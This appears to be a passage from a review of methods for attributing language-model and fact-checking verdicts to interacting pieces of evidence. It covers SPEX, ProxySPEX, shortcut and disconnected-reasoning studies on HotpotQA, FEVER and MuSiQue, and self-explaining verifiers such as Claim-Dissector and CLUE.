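Single-sentence scores left much of the variation unexplained at every length, and interactions accounted for some of it. This is good evidence that the sentences' effects on this model did not simply add up. Faith-Banzhaf predicted the scores slightly better than SPEX for inputs of 16 to 63 sentences. SPEX's advantage is that it still works on longer inputs, where it beat LIME by 0.10 but left more than a third of the variation unexplained.

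The figure of 0.87 for the shortest inputs partly measures how well SPEX compresses the results it was fitted to. Ten sentences have so few subsets that nearly all the test masks must also have been used to fit the formula.

R² is also measured on unusual inputs. A random mask removes about half of the sentences, while a user normally wants to know why the model gave its answer with all of them present. Only a quarter of random masks keep both A and B, and only one in 32 keeps all the pieces of a five-piece combination. If ten sentences each contain the whole answer, a random mask almost never removes all ten, so a formula could have a high R² and still mispredict what the model does without them.

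The second test used inputs closer to the full input. For each number r, the researchers used the surrogate to predict which r sentences would change v most if removed, then removed them and measured the actual change relative to the original score. For inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, removing the sentences SPEX chose changed the output more than removing those chosen by any other method. For longer inputs, SPEX beat the methods that score sentences individually.

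This test chooses all r sentences together, so it can detect redundant evidence such as C and D. But a large change doesn't show why the sentences mattered, because two sentences with independent effects could produce the same result as a conjunctive pair.

### Does a match with gold evidence show that sentences were joined?

Kang and colleagues also compared the reported groups with HotpotQA's gold evidence. They took the ten most important groups from each method and calculated

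Recovery@10 = (1/10) Σ (number of gold sentences in group i / size of group i)

SPEX had the highest recovery rate at every number of masks tested, and it came close to its best result with relatively few. The other methods compared, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, were computed for interactions of up to three sentences, since no question required more.

However, the formula rewards groups that contain only gold sentences, even if they omit some of the gold sentences. Suppose the gold evidence is the three facts about Billy Giles, P, Q and R, and X is an irrelevant sentence.

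| Reported group | Score |
|---|---|
| P | 1 |
| P and Q | 1 |
| P, Q and R | 1 |
| P, Q, R and X | 0.75 |
| P and X | 0.5 |

A single gold sentence gets the same score as the complete group. Kang and colleagues don't say whether they counted single sentences, but the formula allows it. If they did, a method could get credit for finding P, Q and R separately without showing any connection between them. Even if they didn't, the pair P and Q would get the full score, although the answer also needs R.

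Averaging over ten groups also makes the score depend on how a method represents interactions. If the model needs all three facts and no other sentence matters, the only non-zero Möbius coefficient belongs to P, Q and R together. A method that ranked this group first and nine irrelevant groups after it would score 0.1. In the Fourier version, the same joint effect gives equally large coefficients to all seven non-empty groups of P, Q and R. A method that reported those seven groups and three irrelevant ones would score 0.7. Both lists describe the same behaviour, so this difference could explain part of SPEX's advantage, if the researchers ranked its groups by their Fourier coefficients.

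A stricter measure would count only groups that contain gold sentences from at least two articles, and would give a full score only to the complete set. It would also include that set's rank.

The researchers' example with 128 sentences comes closer to this standard. Three of the sentences were gold evidence, and SPEX ranked those three together as the most important interaction of order three. A random guess would have a 1 in 341,376 chance of picking that triple. This shows that SPEX can find a complete group in a long input, but it is only one example, and the triple may not have ranked above all individual sentences and pairs. A direct check would take only eight runs, one for each combination of the three sentences with the other 125 left in place, and would show whether the answer needed all three.

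Sanchez and Yu (2026) raise a related objection in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, which proposes five levels of evidence for judging explanation methods and uses SPEX on HotpotQA as one of its cases. Yu also co-authored SPEX and ProxySPEX. HotpotQA's annotations are a flat set with no logical structure, while SPEX reports what Sanchez and Yu call Boolean interactions. They argue that this mismatch weakens the comparison between the two, and that nobody has shown that different users would understand SPEX's output in the same way.

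They describe the annotations as a set of words, although the SPEX experiment used sentences that annotators had marked. The main objection still holds, because a list containing A and B does not show whether a reader needs both or could use either. In HotpotQA, it is more likely that the reader needs both, since the instructions say the marked sentences should be necessary for the answer, but the dataset cannot show whether SPEX recognises alternatives. FEVEROUS would be a better test because it records alternative evidence sets. On FEVEROUS, a method should find positive interactions within a set and negative ones between sets that can replace each other.

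According to Sanchez and Yu, SPEX has not addressed two of their levels. One requires explanations that are stable and mean the same thing to different users. Since SPEX starts with random lists, a simple first test of stability would be to repeat it with new lists and compare the top groups. The other level requires predictions that researchers confirm through new interventions. Sanchez and Yu conclude that SPEX has not led to actions that improve a model's reasoning.

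An experiment discussed in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) partly answers that last criticism. It used a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the runaway trolley is heading away from five people. Researchers asked the language model GPT-4o mini whether it is true that "you should not pull the lever", and it answered correctly only 8% of the time. Single-word scores attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with synonyms such as "tram" made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". When the researchers replaced all four words, the model almost always answered correctly.

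This tests an interaction by changing the input, which is stronger evidence than agreement with annotations. But it covers a single prompt, and the comparison does not include replacing only "pulling" and "lever". That might have worked just as well, in which case the fix would not have depended on all four words.

### Using boosted trees to reduce the number of runs

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, consider SPEX's tens of thousands of runs too expensive for large models. Their method replaces the coded masks with random ones and trains an inexpensive second model to predict v from them. The procedure has four steps:

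1. Run the language model on random subsets of the sentences.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees on the results.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, without any more runs of the language model, and keep the largest.
4. If it improves the predictions, adjust the remaining coefficients to fit the original results.

A decision tree predicts v through a series of yes-or-no tests. For the film claim, it might test whether A is present and, if so, whether B is present. It would predict 0.9 if both are present and 0.1 otherwise, so its branches represent the interaction. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting errors in the earlier ones.

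A tree usually splits first on a single sentence whose presence changes the average score. This works only if the members of an important group also have some effect in smaller groups, a property Butler and colleagues call hierarchy. To measure it, they took the groups with the largest Fourier coefficients for each input and removed one member at a time from each group. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among those with the largest coefficients.

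That evidence comes from 20 sentiment analysis and image captioning samples, not from question answering. The coefficients also came from SPEX, which was run until its R² exceeded 0.9. The result therefore describes cases that SPEX could explain well, and it may not hold for the HotpotQA inputs that SPEX explained less well.

For conjunctive evidence, though, hierarchy is a mild assumption. It holds for the three facts about Billy Giles even though no fact or pair is enough alone. A random mask that keeps P also keeps Q and R a quarter of the time, so the average v is 0.3 with P and 0.1 without it, and a tree can detect that difference. All the smaller groups have non-zero Fourier coefficients for the same reason.

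Hierarchy fails when effects cancel out. Suppose either of two sentences alone raises v from 0.1 to 0.9, but they contradict each other, so v is 0.1 when both are present. Each sentence then has no effect on average, so splitting on either one first does not improve a tree's predictions. Complete cancellation is probably rare in real evidence, but conflicting sentences could come close to it. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the boosted trees performed poorly in simulations with ten random groups of five units and no effects from smaller groups.

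The tenfold saving was also measured on the sentiment and image-captioning tasks, where ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times faster for sentiment and five times faster for captioning.

For HotpotQA, the researchers used 50 questions with 64 to 128 sentences. They varied the number of runs from 2n log₂(n) to 8n log₂(n), where n is the number of sentences. For 128 sentences, that is 1,792 to 7,168 runs. ProxySPEX predicted the model's scores better than a linear formula with one number per sentence, and its lead grew with more runs. It also found sentences whose removal changed the output more than removing those the linear formula picked. SPEX did not beat the linear formula in the removal test even with the most runs, so SPEX with fewer runs is not a substitute for ProxySPEX.

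In these HotpotQA tests, ProxySPEX found useful information about joint effects with fewer runs. The tests measured prediction and removal but not agreement with gold evidence, so they don't show how often ProxySPEX identified all the sentences needed for an answer.

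## Do models combine the evidence or take shortcuts?

A verifier might judge the film claim from sentence B alone. The interaction between A and B is then 0. It is also 0 if the verifier relies on the claim's wording or on an answer learned in training. In all these cases, an explanation that shows no interaction is correct. Researchers therefore need to check whether a model combined its evidence before they conclude that an explanation method missed a joint effect. Experiments since 2019 have found that models often reach correct answers without combining the evidence. How often this happens depends on the dataset, on what the model learned in training and on whether it writes out its reasoning.

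### Verdicts from the claim alone

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER claims without any evidence. It chose the correct verdict out of three for 61.7% of claims, while always giving the same verdict would have been correct for 33.3%. Much of this success came from phrases that annotators had used when they altered true claims to make false ones. In the training data, 83% of claims containing "did not" were labelled "refuted", as were 90% of those containing "yet to". Knowledge of the world seemed to matter less, because a simpler claim-only model scored 57.3% with pretrained word representations and 54.1% with random ones.

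Verifiers that receive evidence may use it, even though a claim-only classifier shows that they could ignore it. To test whether they do, the researchers built a symmetric test set. For example, one original pair has the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a sentence that confirms it. The researchers wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the sentence call him American. Swapping the two sentences gives two more pairs, in which the sentence refutes the claim. Each claim now appears once with each verdict, so a verifier can't determine the verdict from the claim alone.

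BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER claims to 58.3% on the new pairs, where guessing would score 50%. NSMN, the leading FEVER verifier at the time, fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Some of the new sentences are false, which may also have contributed to these drops. A model that has memorized Roth's nationality could misclassify a pair even if it never relied on phrases like "did not".

Changes to training helped only partly. When Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to claims that broke the usual link between phrase and verdict, BERT reached 61.6%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists a later method that reached 66.3%. But evidence still matters on FEVER. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5% with the claim alone and 88.9% with evidence. A similar reliance on wording may have contributed to the large intercepts that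 Bussotti and colleagues found on AVeriTeC.

### One paragraph at a time

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tested a question-answering model that could not combine paragraphs. The model used BERT to read the question with each of the ten HotpotQA paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The model then gave the answer from the paragraph with the lowest such score. Its F1 score was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best multi-hop system in the comparison.

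In one of their examples, the question is what people used to call the animal whose habitat a certain nature reserve protects. A model is meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo and from another that its former name was the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can skip the first step and go straight to that paragraph.

People could use such shortcuts too. Graduate students scored 82.1 F1 on 200 bridge questions when the researchers withheld one of the two gold paragraphs. Another group, who saw all ten paragraphs, scored 87.4.

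Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

| What the question needs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the distractors contain no other plausible answer | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is enough to find the answer | 26% |
| One paragraph, because it contains all the information | 8% |

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. The question about the actress in *Kiss and Tell* who held a government position, which Patel and colleagues split into two key points, belongs in the second row. Only one actress in its ten paragraphs held such a position, so a model can answer without information about who was in the film.

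Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. On those that clearly required both, the single-paragraph model did little better than chance.

The researchers also tested their model with harder distractors, the paragraphs it scored as most convincing. Its F1 score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but rose to 60.1 after retraining on distractors of this kind, probably because the model had learned to use other cues.

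### The DiRe test

A model that can read only one paragraph at a time reveals weaknesses in a dataset. It can't show whether a more capable model takes the same shortcuts. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, designed a test for any model. DiRe stands for disconnected reasoning, in which a model handles separate facts without using one to select or interpret another. For a question that needs two facts, the test works as follows:

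1. Remove one fact from the context, and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Restore that fact, remove the other one, and record the answer and confidence again.
3. Keep the answer with the higher confidence. If it is correct, the model was able to answer without connecting the facts.

Their example is the question "Which country became independent when the Cold War started?" The two supporting facts are that the Cold War started in 1947 and that India became independent that year. If India is the only country in the context with a date of independence, a model can answer correctly without using the first fact.

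Three facts can be divided into two groups in three ways, and the model fails the test if it can answer under any of these divisions. In the film example, the test would use two of the four runs needed to measure an interaction, the one with only A and the one with only B, and would check whether the answer is correct instead of measuring its probability.

The researchers measured how much of a model's performance depends on disconnected reasoning by taking the lower of its two scores on each question, one from the full context and one from the test. XLNet, a large language model at the time, had a total F1 score of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Only 17.5 of those points required connecting the facts, about the same as for a much older type of network, so most of the apparent progress between the two models came from better use of shortcuts. The researchers also checked the test on a version of XLNet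 that read one paragraph at a time, and it correctly attributed almost all of that model's score to disconnected reasoning.

XLNet may have combined facts more often than the 17.5 points indicate. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the test penalises a model that already knows one of the facts and correctly connects it to the other. A model that guesses correctly from one fact might still use both when it has them.

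They therefore gave a model credit for an answer only if it also classified the context as insufficient after either fact was removed. When the researchers trained XLNet to exploit disconnected reasoning, its F1 score was 59.8 on the original answers and 40.7 under this stricter requirement. It could still reach that second score by checking for each fact separately, without relating the two.

### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

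Trivedi and colleagues went on to design MuSiQue, and they explain its purpose with a calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes a chain of k steps with probability pᵏ. If it can skip the earlier steps and still answer the last one with probability r, its success rate is r however long the chain is. For example, with p = 0.9 and four steps, the full chain succeeds 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time does better.

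Filtering out second questions that models could answer on their own keeps r small. Only 26.5% of the candidates passed this filter. Questions that began a chain also had to be hard to answer without any text, and 74.5% of those passed. For distractors, the researchers used paragraphs that contained answers to other questions in their collection. They removed the intermediate answers from the search query, so the distractors matched the topic without containing the information that connects the questions in a chain. They also kept the training questions, answers and paragraphs separate from those in the test set.

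| F1 score | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Model trained for disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 37.8 |

The one-paragraph model would have scored 59.2 on MuSiQue without the filter, and 85.1 with an ordinary random split. Memorised training material can therefore be as serious a problem as weak distractors.

Models may still be able to take shortcuts on MuSiQue. A model that answered in one pass scored about 42 whether the question had two, three or four hops, while a model that answered one step at a time fell from 57.9 on two-hop questions to 28.1 on four-hop questions. A shortcut that skips to the last step could explain the constant score, although other explanations are possible.

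### Removing a passage that the answer needs

Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, tested more recent language models on MuSiQue by removing the passage for the first step. They also asked each model the first-step question without any passages, to check whether it could answer it from its training alone. The table gives the percentage of two-hop questions that Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly with and without the first-step passage.

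| How the model answered | First fact not known | First fact known |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 26.0 → 20.8 | 33.6 → 33.3 |
| After writing out its reasoning | 40.3 → 14.8 | 40.2 → 30.0 |
| After fine-tuning on MuSiQue | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.5 → 52.2 |

When the model answered directly, the first passage made little difference, so most of its correct answers probably didn't depend on combining the two passages. The model relied on the first passage much more when it wrote out its reasoning. Fine-tuning increased the number of answers that depended on the first passage, but it also increased accuracy without that passage. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned both to combine the passages and to guess better from the second one.

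In all three rows, accuracy fell less when the model already knew the first fact. This suggests that the model often recalled the fact from the missing passage and connected it to the remaining passage. In such cases, an explanation limited to the input would correctly show no interaction between the passages, even though the model had combined two facts. But the model may also have remembered the final answers to some questions about familiar subjects.

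On longer questions, the removal often had little effect. When the fine-tuned model did not know the first fact, its accuracy fell from 57.7% to 54.4% on three-hop questions and rose from 56.2% to 57.2% on four-hop questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that models fail to notice when they lack the information to answer.

Researchers have begun to train models to notice when evidence is missing. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) points out that fact-checking models usually train only on claims with their supporting evidence, so they never learn to change a verdict when that evidence is removed. Its method trains a verifier on claims with and without the evidence and penalises it for keeping its verdict when the evidence is gone. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop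 QA* (2026) uses a sequence of contexts for each question. The model should decline to answer when it has only one of two necessary facts, answer once it has both, and keep its answer when redundant text is added.

### Replacing facts with invented ones

Removing a passage cannot rule out that a model answers from memory, because the model may remember what the passage said. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) replaced the answer at every step of MuSiQue questions with a fictional one and had a language model rewrite the passages to match. They then added distractor passages that branch off from the correct chain at different steps and lead to wrong answers of the same type, such as another place or person.

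Without the passages, neither Qwen2.5 7B nor Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a single question with the exact answer, so memory was no help. The researchers measured how often each model gave it under three conditions:

| Context | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 35.0% | 59.1% |
| Invented facts | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| Invented facts and distractors | 19.3% | 47.7% |

(The paper's main results list 44.3% for Gemini in the last condition.) Other models also did worse on the new dataset than on MuSiQue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 54.9% to 40.3% and GPT-4o from 47.7% to 39.6%. All of these models now have successors.

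Yun and colleagues interpret the falls as signs that the models rely on memory and shortcuts. The models probably did worse partly because memory no longer helped them, but errors in the rewritten passages could also have contributed. Gemini still answered about half of the questions from facts that it could only have found in the passages.

However, it may not have connected those facts. If the question asks for a birthplace, a model could look for the only passage that gives one. The distractors contain the right types of answer but, by design, with different relations from those in the correct chain. For instance, a distractor might say where someone studied instead of where they were born. A model could reject that passage from the wording of the question without working out whose birthplace it needed. Scores fell as the number of hops rose (for Qwen, from 22.8% with two to 12.8% with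 four), but longer chains also came with more distractor chains.

How an invented fact is presented affects whether a model uses it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 language models on single statements that contradicted what they had learned. When a coherent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the short statement, the probability of the answer given in the text rose for every model, by a median of 0.19. A model that doesn't change its answer when one sentence is altered may therefore have processed the sentence but relied more on what it had learned.

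*MemoReason* (2026) tested whether models recall a memorised final answer instead of reasoning. On questions from several subject areas, written and checked by people, direct recall was not the main effect of memory in recent language models. This fits the possibility that memory more often supplies an intermediate fact, as it may have done for Huang and colleagues' model.

### Changing the order of the passages

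Most current language models read from left to right, so the internal representation of a passage can't include anything that comes later. If a model joins facts as it reads, it should do better when the passages follow the order of the reasoning. Huang and colleagues found a small effect of passage order. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B was 1.4 percentage points more accurate with the passages in reasoning order than in the original order, and 2.4 points less accurate with them reversed. But Flan-T5 XL, whose encoder reads in both directions, gained 2.2 points with reasoning order and lost 2.4 with the reverse, so left-to-right reading can't be the only cause.

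*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports a clearer result for five language models. When the researchers placed the necessary passages in different parts of an 18-document context, accuracy fell to the level of the least visible passage. This suggests that the answers depended on both passages, because moving a passage the model ignored should make little difference.

The distance between the passages did not matter in that experiment, whereas Huang and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as distance increased. A likely reason for the difference is that Huang and colleagues kept the last necessary passage at the end of the context and added distractors before it. Increasing the distance therefore also moved the earlier passages towards the middle, where models tend to overlook text.

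In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, models that reason at length before answering performed better than those that don't. They answered as accurately with long, distracting contexts as with only the gold passages. This shows that they can find the necessary evidence, but they could still have used a shortcut in both conditions.

A large order effect can be a sign of a shortcut. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that solved arithmetic problems written to a fixed template but failed when the premises came in random order. The models had learned a pattern that worked for the template.

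### Inside the model

*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes one way a transformer could join two facts in its input. Applied to sentences A and B, it has three stages:

1. At the word "Valdo" in A, the model stores a copy of the film's title. At the word "Porto" in B, it stores a copy of "Valdo".
2. The position of "Porto" uses its stored "Valdo" to find the same name in A, and copies the film's title from there.
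3. When the question mentions the film, the model looks for a place marked with that title and finds "Porto".

In a left-to-right model, the second stage works only if A comes before B. The mechanism comes from earlier theoretical research, and the researchers did not observe it in their own experiments. It shows that a transformer could join facts this way, but not that trained language models do.

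Huang and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. When models answered correctly, they generally gave the most attention to the final passage, which contains the answer. Removing the first passage did not change this attention, so the models did not need the first passage to find the final one. This is consistent with a shortcut. But the experiment changed only the input, not the attention itself, so it does not establish that the attention caused the answer. The models might also have used the first passage elsewhere in their computation.

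A more direct intervention would be to replace the model's internal representation of "Valdo" in A with that of another director, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the answer changes to that director's birthplace.

### Telling a connection from a shortcut

Researchers can make a similar change in the text itself. Suppose the question is "Where was the director of *The Glass Harbour* born?" and the context contains A, B and "Tomas Reen was born in Braga." The table shows what three models would answer after each change. One joins A and B, one relies on B alone, and one answers Porto from what it learned in training.

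| Change | Joins A and B | Relies on B alone | Remembers the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | No answer | Porto | Porto |
| Remove B | No answer | No answer | Porto |
| Replace Porto with Faro in B | Faro | Faro | Porto |
| Name Reen as the director in A | Braga | Porto | Porto |

Only the first and last changes distinguish the model that joins the sentences from both of the others. The first is less reliable, because a model that learned who directed the film during training could answer "Porto" without A and still connect two facts. "No answer" is also ambiguous, because a model could check separately that one passage mentions the film and another gives a birthplace, and give no answer when either is missing. A and B would then have a positive interaction, although the model never compared the two names. So the interactions SPEX found on HotpotQA don't show that the model followed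 the link between the sentences.

Changing the director's name in A tests that link. A model that only checks whether both kinds of passage are present should still answer Porto instead of switching to Braga. Yun and colleagues changed every fact in the chain together, which is closer to replacing Porto with Faro, so a model that relied only on the last passage could still answer correctly.

If the answer stays the same after the name changes, the model may have taken a shortcut or relied on memorized facts about the real director. Fictional names avoid this ambiguity, and a run without passages can confirm that the model cannot answer from memory. The two checks add only two runs per question.

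## Can a system state in words or by design how it joined the evidence?

Some systems account for their own decisions instead of leaving researchers to test the finished model from outside. They calculate the verdict from visible sentence scores, write an explanation, or add citations to the answer. These accounts are easier to read than a list of interactions, but they usually don't show whether the decision needed two pieces of evidence together or only one.

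### A verdict calculated from sentence scores

Claim-Dissector, the 2022 verifier by Fajcik and colleagues, calculates its verdict with a formula that users can inspect. It splits the retrieved articles into blocks of up to 500 tokens, and a language model reads each block together with the claim. An attention layer then passes information between blocks. For each sentence i, the system calculates the probability Pᵢ(y) that the sentence supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant, and a weight Cᵢ that is never negative. The verdict is a weighted average, in which "irrelevant" counts as "not enough information":

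P(y) = Σ Cᵢ Pᵢ(y) / Σ Cᵢ

A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it. If A and B each had a fixed probability of 0.1 for "supported", as each does alone in the film example, no choice of weights could raise the verdict's probability to 0.9. So the formula cannot represent conjunctive evidence when sentence scores are fixed.

But the network calculates each sentence's score after reading the others, so B's probability could be 0.1 without A and 0.9 with it. Claim-Dissector can therefore represent conjunctive evidence in principle, but it combines the sentences inside the network, before the visible formula applies. The output might show 0.9 for both A and B, which are needed together, and 0.9 for both C and D, either of which is enough alone. Deleting A and checking whether B's score falls would distinguish the two cases, but that is again a test from outside the system.

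The results suggest that Claim-Dissector seldom joined sentences from different articles. Fajcik and colleagues examined 1,204 FEVER claims for which every annotator had marked more than one sentence as necessary. For 88% of these claims, the sentences came from different articles and so from different blocks. When the researchers removed the attention layer between blocks, only the weighted average could combine sentences from different blocks, yet accuracy stayed at 80.8%. For 39.5% of the 1,204 claims, the full system gave the right verdict although its five highest-ranked sentences lacked a complete set of gold evidence.

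The gap between verdict accuracy and evidence selection was wider on HoVer. Verdict accuracy fell only from 81.3% on two-article claims to 78.1% on four-article claims. But the share of claims for which the system selected exactly the gold evidence fell from 48.0% to 7.7%, even though the input contained all of that evidence and the test fixed how many pieces to select. For Baleen, a system that searches in several rounds, that share fell only from 47.3% to 33.3%.

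Claim-Dissector is more informative about conflicts because it gives separate probabilities for supporting and refuting. The researchers looked for FEVER claims with at least one sentence above 0.9 for supporting and at least one above 0.9 for refuting, and found 72. They read these and judged that 48 really had evidence on both sides. About half of the 48 conflicts came from ambiguous names. For example, an article on a 2001 film supports the claim "Bones is a movie", while an article on a television series of the same name refutes it.

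### Selecting the evidence first

A rationale is the part of the input that a system selects as the basis for its verdict. If the verifier reads only that part, the remaining text cannot have affected the verdict directly. However, the verifier may not have needed every selected sentence.

Selecting a rationale for a multi-hop claim is difficult because B looks irrelevant until the system has found A. Fajcik and colleagues describe how Subramanian and Lee (2020) and Stammbach (2021) dealt with this by ranking the evidence in rounds. After finding A, such a system can use Valdo's name to find B. On FEVER, one version of Stammbach's system placed a complete set of evidence in the top five for 90.8% of claims, and a version with a second round and linked articles did so for 93.6%. Few FEVER claims need several sentences, so the gain could not have been large. The order of selection shows that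 B depended on A during the search, but the verifier could still have used B alone.

Another approach finds the words whose absence changes the verdict. For comparison with Claim-Dissector, Fajcik and colleagues trained a second model, called a masker, to hide as few words as possible while pushing the verdict towards "not enough information". With conjunctive evidence, such as A and B for the film claim, hiding the key words in A is enough to undermine the claim, so the training does not reward hiding words in B as well. A reader who took the hidden words as the full basis for the verdict would then miss B. With redundant evidence, the masker has to hide words in both C and D.

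The researchers compared both systems with words that annotators had marked in 94 FEVER claims. The F1 score, which here measures only agreement with people, was 71 for the masker, 77 for Claim-Dissector's own word scores and 85 for an average annotator compared with the others.

Graph-based verifiers treat pieces of evidence, or phrases within them, as nodes and pass information along the links between them. One such verifier, DREAM (Zhong and colleagues, 2020), reached 76.9% accuracy on the FEVER test set, compared with 79.3% for the largest version of Claim-Dissector. The rationale can be a part of the graph, which can show overlapping pairs of evidence. But a link shows only that information could pass between two nodes. Removing the link and running the verifier again would show whether the verdict depended on it.

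Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Opinion Matters*, use written text as the basis for the verdict. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model sorts the evidence sentences into those that support the claim and those that refute it.
2. The same model writes one justification from each group.
3. A second model, trained for the task, predicts the verdict from the claim and the two justifications.

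On RAW-FC, a dataset of fact-checked claims with three possible verdicts, this approach reached an F1 score of 0.88, averaged over the verdicts, compared with 0.66 for the best model trained directly on the evidence sentences. Performance fell when the researchers removed either justification, which is good evidence that the second model used both.

In this design, users read the same text that the second model received, but that text only partly records how the evidence affected the verdict. When a claim had no supporting sentences or no refuting sentences, the language model wrote the justification for that side from what it had learned in training. The first step also handles conjunctive evidence badly, because A alone neither supports nor refutes the film claim. If A and B are put in the same group, the language model may join them in its justification, but readers cannot tell whether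 it relied on both sentences or drew the conclusion from its training.

### Explaining uncertainty in words

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* by Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) introduces CLUE, a method that explains why a verifier is uncertain. Most written explanations in fact checking defend a verdict. CLUE instead looks for agreements and conflicts among the claim and the pieces of evidence, then has the verifier explain how they affected its confidence. For a claim with two pieces of evidence, it works as follows:

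1. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the three verdict probabilities, u = −Σ P(y) log P(y). With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.39, while an even split between "supported" and "refuted" gives 0.69.
2. It pairs the claim with each piece of evidence and the two pieces with each other. For each pair of texts, it takes the attention weights from the one attention head in the model's last layer that matters most for the verdict.
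3. It treats these weights as links between words and uses a clustering algorithm to find closely linked groups. Neighbouring words in a group form spans, so the result is a list of span pairs, each with an importance score.
4. Another language model, GPT-4o, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
5. The verifier receives the three most important pairs in its prompt, gives its verdict and then writes the explanation.

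A second version also reduces the verifier's attention to words outside the chosen spans while the verifier writes. It multiplies the weight of each of these words by 0.01 in 100 attention heads, then rescales the weights.

CLUE can link distant pieces of evidence, but its labels do not suit conjunctive evidence. Sentences A and B neither conflict nor repeat each other. If GPT-4o labelled the two mentions of "Valdo" as agreeing, A and B would get the same label as C and D. CLUE also works only with pairs, so it could report that B and E give different birthplaces, but not that this conflict matters to the film claim only when A is present.

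Sun and colleagues tested CLUE on 600 examples from HealthVer, a dataset of health claims, and 600 from DRUID, which is closer to everyday fact checking. In their main experiments, they used three open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters. As a baseline, they asked the models for the conflicting or supporting spans without supplying any.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, 12 times per example. They recorded how much the entropy changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. The score is the correlation between the two, so it is positive if explanations tend to mention the words that changed the uncertainty most.

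| Model and dataset | Prompt only | CLUE | CLUE with changed attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo 2 13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo 2 13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 2 9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE beat the baseline in every case, but its correlations are small. The highest, 0.102, accounts for about 1% of the variation in the size of the entropy change. Four of the six correlations in the last column were statistically significant at the 1% level, but the test treated the 12 changes to each example as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

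The test also does not cover what the explanations are mainly about. If CLUE attributes uncertainty to a conflict between B and E, inserting an adjective doesn't show whether that conflict caused the uncertainty. Removing E and measuring the entropy again would test this more directly.

The explanations also often failed to reflect the span pairs. The best version mentioned 44% of the supplied pairs on HealthVer, and 53% of the pairs it mentioned were not among those supplied. In a check of 150 pairs, 35 had an incomplete or unclear span, such as "D" for "vitamin D", and GPT-4o had labelled 21 incorrectly. Thirteen of those 21 appeared in the final explanations.

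Twelve participants ranked three explanations for 40 claims, one from the baseline and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first 68% of the time for overall quality and 73% of the time for helpfulness. Random ranking would give about 67%, since two of the three explanations came from CLUE. CLUE's advantage with readers was therefore smaller than these percentages suggest, though both versions ranked above the baseline overall.

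### Can readers put a missing citation back?

Citations link an explanation to its sources more directly. In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024) tested citations by hiding those to one source and asking people where they belonged. They used 100 claims from PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims that need several pieces of evidence.

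A language model received a claim, the correct verdict and a selection of numbered evidence passages, and had to write an explanation that cited all of the passages. The researchers chose one passage and removed its number wherever it appeared in the explanation. Five annotators per claim read the passage and marked every sentence in the explanation that should cite it. The F1 score compares their choices with the original citations.

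GPT-4's explanations scored highest, with 0.63 when people had selected the evidence and 0.74 when GPT-4 had. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 scored between 0.49 and 0.53. In a second test, language models replaced the annotators and checked every cited passage. With GPT-4 as the judge, only 31% of GPT-4's explanations had entirely accurate citations when people had selected the evidence, and 9% when GPT-4 had. These percentages depended heavily on the judge, ranging from 19% with Mistral to 66% with GPT-3.5 for the same explanations based on human-selected evidence.

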